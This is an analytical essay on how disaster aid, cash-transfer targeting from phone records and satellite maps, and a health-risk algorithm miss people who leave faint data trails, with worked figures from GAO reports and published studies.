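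How well the helpline worked depended on the disaster. After fires broke out in Los Angeles in January 2025, FEMA answered 99% of calls through the end of the month. On the day before Hurricane Milton reached Florida in October 2024, survivors of earlier storms and people in Milton's path made more than 124,000 calls, and 39% went unanswered. Over the next two weeks, the share of calls unanswered in a day rose as high as 77%, and the average wait as high as 2 hours and 14 minutes. After the Texas floods of July 2025, 84% of calls went unanswered on the worst day. FEMA officials told GAO that they had cut the helpline's extra staffing by about half earlier that year, once call numbers began returning to normal.

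These percentages count calls, not people, and many callers will have tried again. If each call independently has a 16% chance of success, the rate on the worst day in Texas, someone who calls five times has a 58% chance of getting through, and someone who calls ten times has an 83% chance. Survivors with a charged phone and hours to spare are therefore more likely to get through. FEMA says it gives priority to callers who are registering for the first time, so their chances were probably better than these figures suggest. But its average wait times cover only answered calls, which leaves out everyone who gave up.

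Once a helpline is full, the number of phone applications also stops rising with need. FEMA answered about 76,000 calls on the day before Milton's landfall. If that was the most its staff could handle, they would have answered the same number whether 150,000 or 300,000 calls came in, and an analyst looking only at telephone registrations could not have distinguished the two cases.

The helpline worked best after the Los Angeles fires, where survivors used it for the smallest share of applications. More than 20,000 people registered by phone there, about 7% of all applications, compared with about 18% in the other three disasters combined.

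| Disaster | Applications | Applicants who received aid | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Helene, 2024 | 1,515,910 | 815,483 | 54% |
| Hurricane Milton, 2024 | 1,078,702 | 300,891 | 28% |
| Los Angeles fires, 2025 | 274,663 | 35,027 | 13% |
| Texas floods, 2025 | 10,645 | 3,752 | 35% |

These GAO figures show that the number of applications is a poor measure of need, even among people who manage to apply. Los Angeles had 26 times as many applications as the Texas floods, but only nine times as many recipients. Officials in one locality thought that many people had applied just to find out whether they qualified. The number of recipients is also an imperfect measure of need, because some eligible people drop out before they receive aid.

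Some applicants may stop pursuing aid because they misread FEMA's letters, state and local officials told GAO in 2020. After Hurricanes Helene and Milton, FEMA wrote to some applicants to ask for insurance documents, but the letters opened with "assistance not approved" in bold type, and some survivors took them for a final refusal. FEMA began sending clearer versions in January 2025.

An application can also leave out the fact that matters most. According to GAO's *Disaster Assistance* (2019), FEMA's form after the 2017 hurricanes asked about disabilities in a way that was easy to misinterpret, which may have led fewer people to report one. Anyone who left a disability out had still applied for help, but FEMA lacked the information it needed to help them properly. GAO's *After Disaster Strikes, Are People with Disabilities Getting the Help They Need?*, published in November 2026, still criticises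 the form for using difficult words without explaining them.

### What a 2% share can't show

For years, FEMA also sent staff from door to door in disaster areas to explain its programmes and register people on the spot. In a memorandum of 2 May 2025, it told regional leaders to stop canvassing unless local partners came along (Taft, 2025, *FEMA Is Ending Door-to-Door Canvassing in Disaster Areas*, WIRED). Its stated aim was to concentrate on "more targeted venues" and work more closely with states and charities. FEMA ended canvassing altogether in a second memorandum on 26 June. Its teams now work at fixed sites such as libraries and fire stations.

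The June memorandum argued that these teams had produced less than 2% of registrations in past disasters. GAO's figures agree. The teams registered just over 52,000 of the 2.88 million applicants in the four disasters, or 1.8%. (In Texas they were already working at fixed sites, but Texas had too few applicants to change the result much.)

State officials objected that canvassers reach people who can't easily get to a recovery centre, including older and disabled people, rural residents and those without a phone or internet access. If that is right, canvassers should be expected to produce only a small share of applications. Suppose 4% of eligible survivors can't apply any other way. Even if canvassers found all of them and nobody else, they would produce only 4% of eligible applications, and a smaller share of all applications, since some come from ineligible people.

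The effect of ending the visits would have depended on how many of the 52,000 would not have applied without one, which the 1.8% share does not show. There would have been 5,200 fewer applications if the proportion were one in ten, and 41,600 fewer if it were eight in ten.

Canvassers in Los Angeles seem to have mattered more than their share of registrations implies. They reached nearly 27,000 people, and FEMA found more than 4,000 of them eligible for aid. About 35,000 applicants had received aid by the end of September 2025, so people the canvassers reached may have been about one in nine recipients. But some had probably applied before anyone knocked, and others would have applied later without a visit, so this is closer to an upper limit on the canvassers' effect than an estimate of it.

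FEMA could measure the effect of canvassing directly by choosing at random which of a set of similar neighbourhoods to canvass, then counting everyone who applied in each, by any route. Suppose the canvassed and uncanvassed groups each contain 1,000 damaged homes, and 600 households apply in the canvassed group, 60 of them at the door. If 595 households apply in the other group, canvassing added only five applications. If 550 apply, it added 50. Canvassers took 10% of the applications in their group in both cases, so that share doesn't show how many applications canvassing added.

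The trial should also count how many of the extra applicants qualify for aid and what each one costs to reach, as trials of help with other benefit applications have done. FEMA's concern is reasonable, because a worker at a busy recovery centre may register more people in a day than one who goes door to door. But the percentage in its memorandum doesn't measure that either. Because FEMA ended canvassing everywhere at once, it left no canvassed areas for comparison.

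### A compulsory email address

Less than seven weeks after the June memorandum, FEMA made another change affecting people with faint data trails. From 12 August 2025, its registration system required every applicant to give an email address, which had been optional. WIRED obtained the internal document announcing the change, which described setting up an email account as "quick and easy". FEMA said the requirement would help it prepare for digital payments, following a presidential order against paper ones, and keep applicants better informed.

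Two FEMA workers, in Missouri and Tennessee, told WIRED that the rule had already caused problems. One had watched a colleague send a survivor who had no email address away with handwritten instructions for opening a Hotmail account, and doubted that the person would manage it. Another employee said that email was a serious barrier for many older people even when they had an address, because the email is only a notice that they have a letter, and they must pass several identity checks on FEMA's website to read it. The employees who objected wanted FEMA to modernise the old system, which one former worker said crashed daily, without excluding people who don't use email.

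The email requirement affects every route into the programme. People without internet access could previously apply by phone or in person and receive FEMA's letters by post. Once the software rejects forms without an email address, applying through the helpline or a recovery centre no longer helps people who don't have one. In late 2023, about 17% of households in Missouri and 20% in Tennessee did not use the internet at home, according to federal survey data cited by WIRED, and offline households across the country were more likely to have incomes below $25,000. Some of these households will have email on a phone or through a relative, so the figures don't measure how many the rule excludes.

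FEMA also stated in its document that more than 80% of survivors already apply online. That is higher than the 70% in GAO's report, perhaps because it includes the mobile app. Like the 2% figure for canvassing, it covers only people who succeeded in applying. Up to a fifth of applicants still apply offline, which would be as many as 576,000 people in the four disasters GAO studied. If nine in ten of them had an email address, the rule would still have stopped about 58,000 applications, more than the canvassers registered.

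It is unclear whether the email rule was still in force in late 2026. By then, the larger question was whether survivors could apply for federal aid at all. *FEMA won't help Texans after July 2026 floods* (Foxhall, 2026) reported in October that Texans would receive no individual aid from FEMA for that summer's floods, as the agency told states to take the lead in disaster response. The governor was considering an appeal. Such a decision removes everyone affected by a disaster from FEMA's candidate list, including those who would have applied. States may not fill the gap. According to a National Emergency Management Association count cited by GAO, only 16 states run their own programme of aid to individuals, and another eight run one solely for needs that other aid has not met.

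### Who appears in phone location data

Posts, calls and applications all require a survivor to do something. Phone location data seem to avoid this problem, because apps record a phone's position without its owner reporting anything. Analysts use them to estimate how many people a disaster has displaced and where they have gone. They first infer each phone's home from where it spent its nights before the disaster. Afterwards they count the phones that spend their nights elsewhere, and scale the result up to the whole population:

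estimated displaced people = population × (phones that moved / phones observed)

This works if people with phones in the data are displaced as often as everyone else. Suppose a town has 8,000 residents who appear in the data in proportion to their numbers, and 2,000 who don't appear at all. The storm displaces 10% of the first group and 40% of the second, perhaps because the second group lives in flimsier houses. The true number of displaced people is 1,600, but the formula gives 1,000. A phone that goes silent is another difficulty, because its owner may have fled, lost it or simply run out of power. (Some analysts treat a fall in activity as a sign of distress, which is a different method with its own assumptions.)

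To see who is missing from phone data, researchers need an independent list of people to compare it with. In 2021, Amanda Coston and co-authors used North Carolina's voter records, which show who voted at each polling place. They compared these records with a commercial dataset of phones recorded at the same places on election day in 2018. Older and non-White voters were less likely to appear in the phone data.

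The gaps depend on which apps supply the data. *One country, multiple portraits* (Cabrera, Rowe and colleagues, 2026) compared data from Facebook and Veraset with the 2020 census in Mexico's 2,478 municipalities. Veraset is a company that combines location data from many apps. Facebook covered ten to a hundred times as much of the population as Veraset, and covered it fairly evenly. Veraset's users were concentrated in larger, wealthier and better-connected places.

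In the Veraset data, coverage rose roughly with population to the power of 0.35, so a city of a million people would have about five times the coverage of a town of 10,000. For Facebook the exponent was only 0.03, and the city's coverage would be about 15% higher than the town's. If the city's coverage in a Veraset-like dataset were 0.5%, an analyst would see 5,000 phones there and only ten in the town. If a flood then displaced 5% of the residents of each, the analyst could estimate the city's displacement fairly precisely, but there would be a 60% chance that none of the town's ten phones had moved. In that case, the analyst would estimate that nobody had left the town, when 500 people had fled.

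Cabrera and colleagues found that neighbouring municipalities tend to have similar gaps, especially in the Veraset data, so using data from the next town may not help much. However, their models predicted a municipality's coverage better when they included its neighbours' coverage, which could help an agency estimate where its data are thin. Facebook's even coverage between municipalities doesn't prove that it covers rich and poor people equally within each one. Both comparisons also describe ordinary conditions, before any storm has cut the power.

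People who do appear in the data can still be underrepresented. In the ten US cities that den Nijs and colleagues studied, a high share of Black residents in a census tract was associated with fewer data points per user. The difference was as large as 16.4% in Los Angeles but only 1.4% in San Jose. The team also divided New York's users into 20 equal groups by how much data they produced, and mapped each group's trips. The groups travelled between broadly the same parts of the city, but the number of trips on each route differed greatly. The users who produced the most data made remarkably few trips in Manhattan and many more on Staten Island. An agency that used the raw traces to plan buses or shelters for evacuees could therefore identify the right routes but send the wrong amount of help along each.

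Dropping light users from the data is especially harmful when analysts are trying to tell who has moved after a disaster. Veraset's method assigns a home only to phones with enough night-time activity, and analysts can't tell whether someone has moved if they don't know where that person lived.

### A damage map joined to a benefits app

GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people cash, has tried paying hurricane survivors without waiting for them to report damage. After Hurricane Ian struck Florida in 2022, it chose areas by combining poverty data with the results of Google software that detects damaged buildings in aerial images. It then invited people in those areas through Propel, an app Americans use to check their food benefit balance. It used the app again after Hurricane Helene in 2024.

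The design removes several obstacles that FEMA's applicants face. Aerial images show a broken roof whether or not anyone has called about it. People who receive food benefits have already proved to a government agency that their income is low, so the charity doesn't need to ask them for the same documents. And the invitation comes to them, so they don't have to know that the programme exists.

But a household gets onto the candidate list only if its area shows visible damage, it receives food benefits, and someone in it uses this app. Suppose 1,000 poor households have damaged homes. If the images pick out the areas where 70% of them live, 80% of those receive food benefits and 30% of those use the app, the list contains 168 households, or 17%. (These percentages are invented.) The other 832 include people whose homes flooded under an intact roof, people who qualify for food benefits but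 never claimed them, many immigrants whose legal status bars them from the benefits, and people without a smartphone. Even a household that passes all three filters can fail to see the invitation in time if its phone battery is dead.

How much this matters depends on the budget and on what other help is available. A charity with money for 150 households could spend all of it on the 168 and make few inclusion errors. It would also reach them sooner than a team searching house by house for survivors. If a government used the same list for its main relief programme, the other 832 households would have no other source of help. A more accurate damage map would add only those who already received food benefits and used the app.

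## Does choosing aid recipients from mobile phone records miss the poorest?

GiveDirectly's hurricane payments went to people whom a welfare office had already judged poor. Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, had no official list of poor people when the pandemic arrived. Its last census, in 2011, had not asked about income or possessions. In April 2020 the government launched Novissi, an emergency programme that paid about $20 a month. People applied by dialling a short code on any mobile phone, and payments came as mobile money, a phone account balance that the owner can spend or exchange for cash.

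Novissi first paid people around the capital, Lomé, whose voter roll entry listed an informal occupation such as hairdresser or taxi driver. Later that year, to reach the rural poor, the government worked with GiveDirectly to choose recipients from their phone records.

### From call logs to cash

The method starts with a survey that measures how poor a sample of people are, ideally by adding up everything each household consumes. Togo had done this in person for 6,171 households in 2018 and 2019. The pandemic ruled out another in-person survey, so in September 2020 interviewers phoned 8,915 subscribers in poor rural areas and asked the shorter set of questions used in a proxy means test.

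Phone companies then supply their logs for the same people. A log shows who called or texted whom, when, for how long and through which mast, but not the content. It can also include top-ups, data use and mobile money payments. Software condenses each log into hundreds of statistics, such as the number of different contacts or the share of calls made at night. A machine-learning model learns which combinations of statistics are associated with poverty in the surveyed sample, and can score every active subscriber in the country at almost no extra cost. The programme pays subscribers, starting with those who have the lowest scores, until the money runs out.

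The model is trained to predict surveyed poverty from phone records, so a faint data trail can help a person get selected for aid. But light phone use alone is a weak sign of poverty. In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) tested a rule that chose the people who spent least on calls and texts. It selected 32% of the rural poor, when a lottery would have selected 30%. Much of the full model's predictive power comes from where people live. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with consumption across the country, and a version that used only the locations of calls reached 0.42.

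*Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (2026), which covers four countries, reports that phone records predict long-term poverty, such as a lack of assets, better than short-lived hardship. A programme for people who have just lost their income needs to detect short-lived hardship.

### How well the model chose in Togo

The rural phase of Novissi covered only the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons (the country's smallest districts) and had enough money for 29% of the people who registered there. Aiken and colleagues compared the model with other ways of choosing recipients, and repeated the comparison for a hypothetical national programme. The table shows the share of the poorest 29% of phone users whom each method would have selected.

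| Method | Rural programme | National simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Informal occupation (Novissi's first rule) | 22% | 24% |
| Lottery | 30% | 29% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 33% | 48% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 39% | 45% |
| Farm workers first | 41% | 52% |
| Phone model | 47% | 50% |
| Index of household assets | 30% | 54% |
| Proxy means test | not tested | 63% |

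In the paper's headline result, the phone model cut exclusion errors by 4–21% compared with the geographic options open to the government. These are relative reductions. In the rural programme, the model missed 53% of the poor, 21% fewer than the 67% missed by paying the poorest cantons. In the national simulation, it missed 50% instead of 52%, or 4% fewer. But its errors were 9–35% higher than those of methods that need a full register of households, which Togo did not have. These methods ranged from the asset index, which missed 46% of the poor, to the proxy means test, which missed 37%.

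The rural test defined poverty using a proxy means test, because the phone interviews did not measure consumption, and that proxy means test explains only about 48% of the variation in consumption. The national figure for the proxy means test is a best case, because the researchers fitted and tested the formula on the same survey.

The model also loses accuracy quickly. When the model and phone records were roughly 18 months out of date, the share of recipients who were actually poor fell by 10–14%, nearly as much as the method had gained over geographic targeting. A programme therefore needs a recent survey, but Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Poverty Mapping* that surveys are often sparse where deprivation is worst.

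A larger limitation is that every percentage in the table describes people with phones. Of the 6,171 households surveyed in person, the national simulation used only the 4,171 that gave a number matching the companies' records. Households that gave no number were poorer on average, consuming $1.75 per person a day compared with $2.56 for those that gave one. Some households that gave no number may have owned a phone and preferred not to share the number.

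### Where people dropped out

A poor person had to get through several stages before the model could affect whether they received aid. Aiken and colleagues estimated the losses at each stage, and their figures allow a rough calculation for 1,000 poor adults in the eligible cantons.

| Stage | Share who pass | Adults left |
|---|---|---|
| Registered to vote | 87% | 870 |
| Tried to sign up for Novissi | 40% | 348 |
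| Completed the sign-up | 72% | 251 |
| Had used the SIM card recently enough to have a score | 73% | 183 |
| Received a low enough score | 61% | 112 |

On these figures, Novissi's rural phase reached about one poor adult in nine. The calculation assumes that poor adults pass each stage as often as everyone else and that the stages are independent, neither of which is quite true. Among phone users, for instance, those who tried to sign up were poorer than average. The 73% is also a low estimate, because some people registered with a spare SIM card. At the high estimate of 97%, the final number would be 148. (The model did better among people who completed the sign-up, finding 61% of the poor, than among all rural phone users, where it found 47%.)

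This table has no row for lack of a phone because the 40% figure already accounts for it. Aiken and colleagues divided the number of attempts by all registered voters, with or without phones. In 2018–19, about 15% of households nationally and 23% of rural households had no phone, and only half of rural adults owned one themselves. If only half of voters owned a phone in late 2020, the 40% who tried would be equivalent to 80% of phone owners, and lack of a phone would explain why most of the others never tried. Ownership had probably risen by then, and people could put their own SIM card into a borrowed phone, so lack of a phone is likely to explain a smaller share of those who never tried.

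Fairness checks that use phone records also leave out people without phones. Aiken and colleagues found that the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, but their check covered only heads of household with matched phone records. In rural Togo, 33% of women owned a phone, compared with 71% of men, so the programme could reach far fewer women even if the model treated those in its data fairly.

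### Putting households without phones first or last

Two of the Togo researchers, Emily Aiken and Joshua Blumenstock, also worked on a study in Afghanistan that did include households without phones. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2022) uses data from a government programme for the "ultra-poor" in 80 of the poorest villages of Balkh province. Neighbours ranked households by wealth, and officials checked the poorest against six criteria, such as having no adult man with an income. About 6% of households qualified. The researchers treated the programme's decisions as ground truth and tested how closely phone records could reproduce them.

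Among 535 households whose phone numbers matched one company's records, the phone model identified 42% of the ultra-poor. An asset index identified 49%, measured consumption identified 45%, and a lottery would have selected 27%. A model that combined phone, asset and consumption data identified 55%, because each source tended to misclassify different households.

But 28% of ultra-poor households had no phone, compared with 12% of the others. The team therefore tested two rules, one that served households without phones first and one that served them last. It scored each rule by the probability that it would rank a random ultra-poor household as poorer than a random other household, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Serving households without phones first scored 0.68, close to the asset index's 0.72, while serving them last scored 0.51.

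Those scores average over every possible budget. At the programme's actual budget, the two rules did about equally well. The programme had places for about 5.5% of households, while 16% had no phone. Serving households without phones first therefore amounted to a lottery among them, which reached 11% of the ultra-poor. Serving them last gave every place to phone owners with low scores, which reached 12% of the ultra-poor but left those without a phone no chance of aid. Both rules reached about twice the share of the ultra-poor that a lottery among all households would (5%), but they helped entirely different people.

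A rule that favours people without phones also gives everyone else a reason to hide theirs. All of these results depend on every phone company sharing its records. When the team counted households on other networks as having no record, as an agency with data from a single company would have to, both rules did about as well as choosing at random.

### Bangladesh, where households without phones were not poorer

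*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) reports the first direct comparison of phone records, proxy means tests and community-based targeting, carried out in Cox's Bazar, a district in southern Bangladesh. In early 2023 the researchers listed about 106,000 households in 201 villages and surveyed the consumption of 5,006 of them. They obtained phone records, with consent, from all four phone companies in the area. In 180 neighbourhoods, groups of 12 to 25 residents met and ranked the households around them. GiveDirectly paid about $300 each to 22,000 households, or 21% of those listed.

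The researchers then asked what share of the households chosen by each method would really be among the poorest 21%.

| Method | Chosen households that are among the poorest 21% |
|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 52% |
| Ten-question poverty scorecard | 42% |
| Phone model | 32% |
| Neighbours' ratings, collected in private | 31% |
| Community-based targeting | 26% |
| Poorest localities first | 24% |
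| Lottery | 21% |

The phone model performed better than the community meetings but much worse than the proxy means test. The task was hard for every method because households within one small region differ less from each other than households across a whole country. The proxy means test had some advantages that one used in practice would lack, since the team fitted it to fresh local data and included 45 facts about each household, some of which applicants could misreport.

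Consumption may be an unfair measure of how well the meetings worked, because participants had to identify the households with the lowest "socio-economic status". They were about 12 percentage points more likely to pick a household headed by a widow or widower than a similar household with the same consumption. If widowhood brings hardships that a consumption survey does not record, some of the choices that look like errors by that measure were good decisions. The meetings did about as well as the phone model when judged against households' own view of how well off they were.

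Residents were also 35 percentage points more likely to call the meetings fair than the phone model. The comparison is loose, because the meetings had allocated much smaller payments (about $9) and had done so more recently, and the team had told residents almost nothing about how the phone model worked.

In the Bangladesh results, having little or no phone data helped some households and harmed others within the same programme. Among households with phones and equal consumption, those that made more calls and sent more texts were less likely to be chosen, by 8 percentage points for each standard deviation of phone use. But the 6% of households without a usable phone record were ranked last in the simulations, so in practice they received nothing.

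That rule would have shut out a disproportionately poor group in Togo and Afghanistan, but not in Cox's Bazar. There, households without phones made up 4% of the sample and consumed an average of $6.49 per person a day, adjusted for local prices, compared with $6.15 for households with phones. With only about 200 households without phones, the difference is well within sampling error, so it does not show that they were richer, but the result does contradict the usual assumption that they must be poorer. Once nearly every household has a phone, the few without one may lack it for reasons other than poverty.

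### When a cheaper, less accurate method does more good

At least fifty low- and middle-income countries use proxy means tests, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026), but few researchers have asked when a programme would do better to spend less on finding the poor and more on paying them. Aiken and colleagues made that comparison in Bangladesh. Surveying a household for the proxy means test cost $1.25, a community meeting cost $2.33 per household, and scoring one more household from phone records cost almost nothing. Both the phone model and the proxy means test also needed a consumption survey, which cost $46,600.

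A programme with $5 million and 100,000 households to screen could pay each recipient $229 if it used the proxy means test, or $236 if it used the phone model. To weigh the extra $7 against the phone model's extra errors, the team assumed that the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to the cube of a person's consumption, so it does eight times as much good for someone who consumes half as much. On that assumption, the proxy means test achieved 58.5% of the benefit of perfect, costless targeting, compared with 45.1% for the phone model, 38.8% for community meetings and 32.6% for a lottery.

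Phone records can become the better choice when a small budget has to cover a large population. Bangladesh has 41 million households, and some of its national cash programmes have budgets of only about $10 million. Screening every household with a proxy means test would cost $51 million at $1.25 each, and the test more typically costs $4.00. At $4.00 per household and with the accuracy measured in Bangladesh, phone records do more good than the test when the budget is below $15 per household screened, where surveying would use more than a quarter of the money. With the accuracy measured in Togo, where the phone model came closer to the proxy means test, the threshold is $51 per household.

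The team compared these thresholds with the social assistance budgets of 95 countries. Ten countries budgeted less than $15 per household and another 19 budgeted between $15 and $51, so the team estimated that phone-based targeting would be best for up to 30% of countries' programmes.

The upper end of that estimate is doubtful. The Togo data behind the $51 threshold leave out households without a matched phone number. Those households were poorer, so leaving them out makes the phone model look better than it is. The data behind the $15 threshold include such households, but they come from a place where very few households lacked phones and those few were not poorer. Neither threshold applies to a country where a large, poor minority has no phone.

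The comparison also leaves out other factors, which affect it in both directions. A government can spread the cost of a proxy means test by using it for several years, but its accuracy falls by about 9 percentage points for each year that the data age. Counting the time people spend answering the survey would add roughly 9% to the cost.

The paper gives the wrong survey cost for its Togo comparison, in which the phone model does slightly better (68.1% of the possible benefit, against 65.7%). It reports a cost of $4.00 per household, but its total screening cost of $311,650 for 207,000 households matches a cost of $1.25. At $4.00, the total would be about $880,000 and the phone model's lead would be larger, at least among people with phones.

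### Errors in poverty maps

Satellite images cover every village, whether or not anyone there owns a phone. Researchers train a model to predict surveyed wealth from features of the images, such as buildings and roads, and then use it to map wealth in places no surveyor has visited. Novissi used such a map to pick its 100 cantons, so an error in the map could exclude poor people before anyone looked at their phone records. The map's estimates for cantons had a correlation of 0.57 with consumption in the 2018–19 survey, although that survey visited too few households in each canton for a precise check.

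*Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock, 2023) tested such maps in ten countries. The maps ranked places fairly well across a whole country (rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.83), but less well among rural places alone (0.40 to 0.82) or urban places alone (0.51 to 0.74). Much of their apparent accuracy came from separating towns from countryside. An agency looking for a city's poorest neighbourhoods would therefore be wrong to rely on a map's national score.

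The team then simulated programmes that gave aid to the poorest fifth of places. In eight countries, including India, Kenya and Nigeria, rural areas received 1 to 5 percentage points less of the aid than they should have according to the survey data. Where nearly all of the poorest places are villages, almost any error has this effect, because it usually replaces a village with somewhere less poor, and some of those replacements are urban. In the Philippines and the United States, where wealth is less closely tied to living in a city, rural areas received 2 to 3 points too much. There the model had apparently learned that built-up places are rich, and so missed poor people in cities.

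These two errors need different corrections. Adjusting the predictions so that average urban and rural wealth matched the survey moved aid towards rural areas. This helped in several of the eight countries but could make targeting worse in the other two. Setting separate quotas for urban and rural places brought their shares of aid close to the right level everywhere, but it would not help an agency find the poor within a city. Both corrections required reliable information on which places were urban. The benefit largely disappeared when the team predicted this from the same images.

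Satellite models tend to make poor regions look richer than they are and rich regions look poorer. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025) presents a correction that almost removed this tendency from regional averages, at least in regions with 100 or more survey sites. The correction cannot help a model detect poverty that leaves no visible mark on the landscape.

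Combining satellite and phone data improves a map further. Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, used both to rank Sri Lanka's 13,985 smallest administrative divisions. Their best model found 83% of the poorest quarter, while choosing the places that were darkest at night found 45%. But "poorest" meant lowest on an index of assets and housing from the 2012 census. When the team compared that index with consumption estimates for larger districts, only 17 of the 25 poorest districts were the same on both measures. A model could therefore match the index perfectly and still miss many places where people consume least.

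Accuracy also varied widely between regions. When the team trained the model without one province and tested it there, the model found 94% of the poorest quarter of divisions in Western Province, around the capital, but only 46% in the Northern Province, which was badly affected by the civil war. Errors were about 11% larger in the third of divisions that differed most from their neighbours than in the third that differed least. The first group includes rich enclaves as well as poor ones, so the figure does not show how often the map misses a poor division in a wealthy area.

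Algama and colleagues warn that the phone data poorly represent people who have no phone, share one or use another network, and that averaging their neighbours' records does not fix this. They advise that a low score for poverty should not by itself exclude a household. They suggest using the rankings to decide where to send surveyors, extending outreach to areas where the data are sparse, and giving people a way to appeal. Their phone and satellite data date from 2013, so the map is a test of the method rather than a current guide to where Sri Lanka's poor live.

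### Coverage, poverty and the alternative

A short formula shows when phone records are the better choice:

share of the poor reached = share of the poor with phone records × share of those whom the model selects

In rural Togo, the phone model selected 47% of poor phone users, while paying the poorest prefectures would have selected 39%. Novissi paid only by mobile money, so people without phones would have received nothing under either method. A geographic programme that handed out cash in person might have reached more poor people, though more slowly and with a greater risk of infection. If it had also selected 39% of poor people without phones, the phone model would have reached more of the poor only if at least 83% of them had phone records (0.39 / 0.47). Only 77% of rural households had a phone in 2018–19, and the poorest were probably less likely to have one.

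Missing phone records made little difference in Cox's Bazar. The phone model identified 32% of the poor with no records for 6% of households, and complete records would have raised that to about 34%. A proxy means test identified 52% and was affordable. Phone ownership was the obstacle in Afghanistan, where more than a quarter of the households the programme was meant to help would have had no score.

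An agency can find out which of these cases it faces through the survey it needs for training the model, by asking households whether they own a phone and measuring the consumption of those that don't. It can't learn this from phone records, however many it has. Interviewers have to do the survey in person, because a phone survey like Togo's in 2020 can't reach anyone without a phone.

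## What goes wrong when past health spending stands in for need?

Many poor people in Togo left no phone records, but American health insurers have records on everyone they cover, because hospitals and doctors send them a claim for each treatment. Health systems use these claims to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used algorithms for this. *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* (Morse) identified its developer as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year.

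The developer trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. Its inputs came from the previous year's claims and included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for the programme. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling those of their patients who scored between the 55th and 97th percentiles.

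### Equal scores, unequal illness

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015 with their medical records for the year each score was meant to predict. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Physical measurements and blood tests also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

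The cost predictions were nevertheless fairly accurate for both groups. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. An auditor comparing predicted and actual costs would have found little wrong.

This happens because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Suppose each condition leads to $5,000 of spending in one group and $4,000 in another. A patient correctly forecast to cost $20,000 would then have four conditions in the first group and five in the second. Spending per condition has the same effect as the reporting rate in the storm example, and better forecasting cannot correct for it.

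All these patients had insurance, but insured people can still lack transport, childcare or time off work. They may also distrust doctors or receive worse treatment. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor. In their own data, Black patients made fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.3 a year, against 4.9) but almost twice as many emergency visits. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) points out that cost can also understate need across an institution if many of its patients are underinsured or undertreated.

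A simple head count would also have missed that too few Black patients were selected. They had an average of 1.9 chronic conditions, compared with 1.2 for White patients, so a selection based on illness would have included more of them. But they made up 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, which could look like favourable treatment.

Leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent the error, because the other inputs recorded how much care each patient had received. Someone who saw few specialists last year will probably see few next year, and a model can learn this pattern without data on race. Adding race would probably have changed little, since patients with equal scores already had similar costs.

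Giving a model more information can make its selections worse. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) trained a simple model and a complex one with more inputs to predict cost, using a synthetic dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues released in place of the confidential records. The simple model identified more high-need patients at every programme size. The extra inputs presumably helped the complex model predict who would receive expensive care rather than who was ill.

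### Predicting illness instead

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models, changing only the training target. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted "avoidable" cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would be active in the coming year. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

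| Training target | Black share of those selected | Share of all patients' total costs | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Selecting patients by predicted conditions instead of predicted total cost nearly doubled the share who were Black and captured 41% more of the active conditions. These patients accounted for 27% less of total spending, but almost as much of the avoidable spending. The programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises and tend to increase spending on primary care, so a hospital that cared only about emergency and inpatient bills would have lost little by selecting on illness.

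The number of conditions is still only a proxy for how much someone would benefit. A patient with two uncontrolled conditions may gain more from a dedicated nurse than one with five stable ones, although health systems assume that the sickest patients benefit most. Avoidable cost might be the better target in such cases, but it too depends on who goes to hospital.

The study's best-known result, an increase in the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%, came from a simulation rather than from any of these models. Starting with the original algorithm's top 3%, Obermeyer and colleagues repeatedly replaced a healthier White patient above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This shows that the disparity was large, but a hospital could not select patients this way, because the simulation used illnesses recorded during the year the algorithm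 was meant to predict. The simulation also never brought in sicker White patients from below the threshold, so 46.5% is probably higher than the Black share among the sickest 3% of all patients.

Optum called the study's conclusions "misleading", Morse reported, because health systems were supposed to combine the cost model with other information, especially doctors' knowledge of their patients. At this hospital, doing so made little difference. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each score band. Choosing the same number of patients by worst predicted health would have raised the Black share to 29.2% and covered more than twice as many active conditions. Administrative factors, such as a patient's practice, also affected enrolment, so doctors were not solely responsible for the result.

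### What the developer, regulators and auditors did

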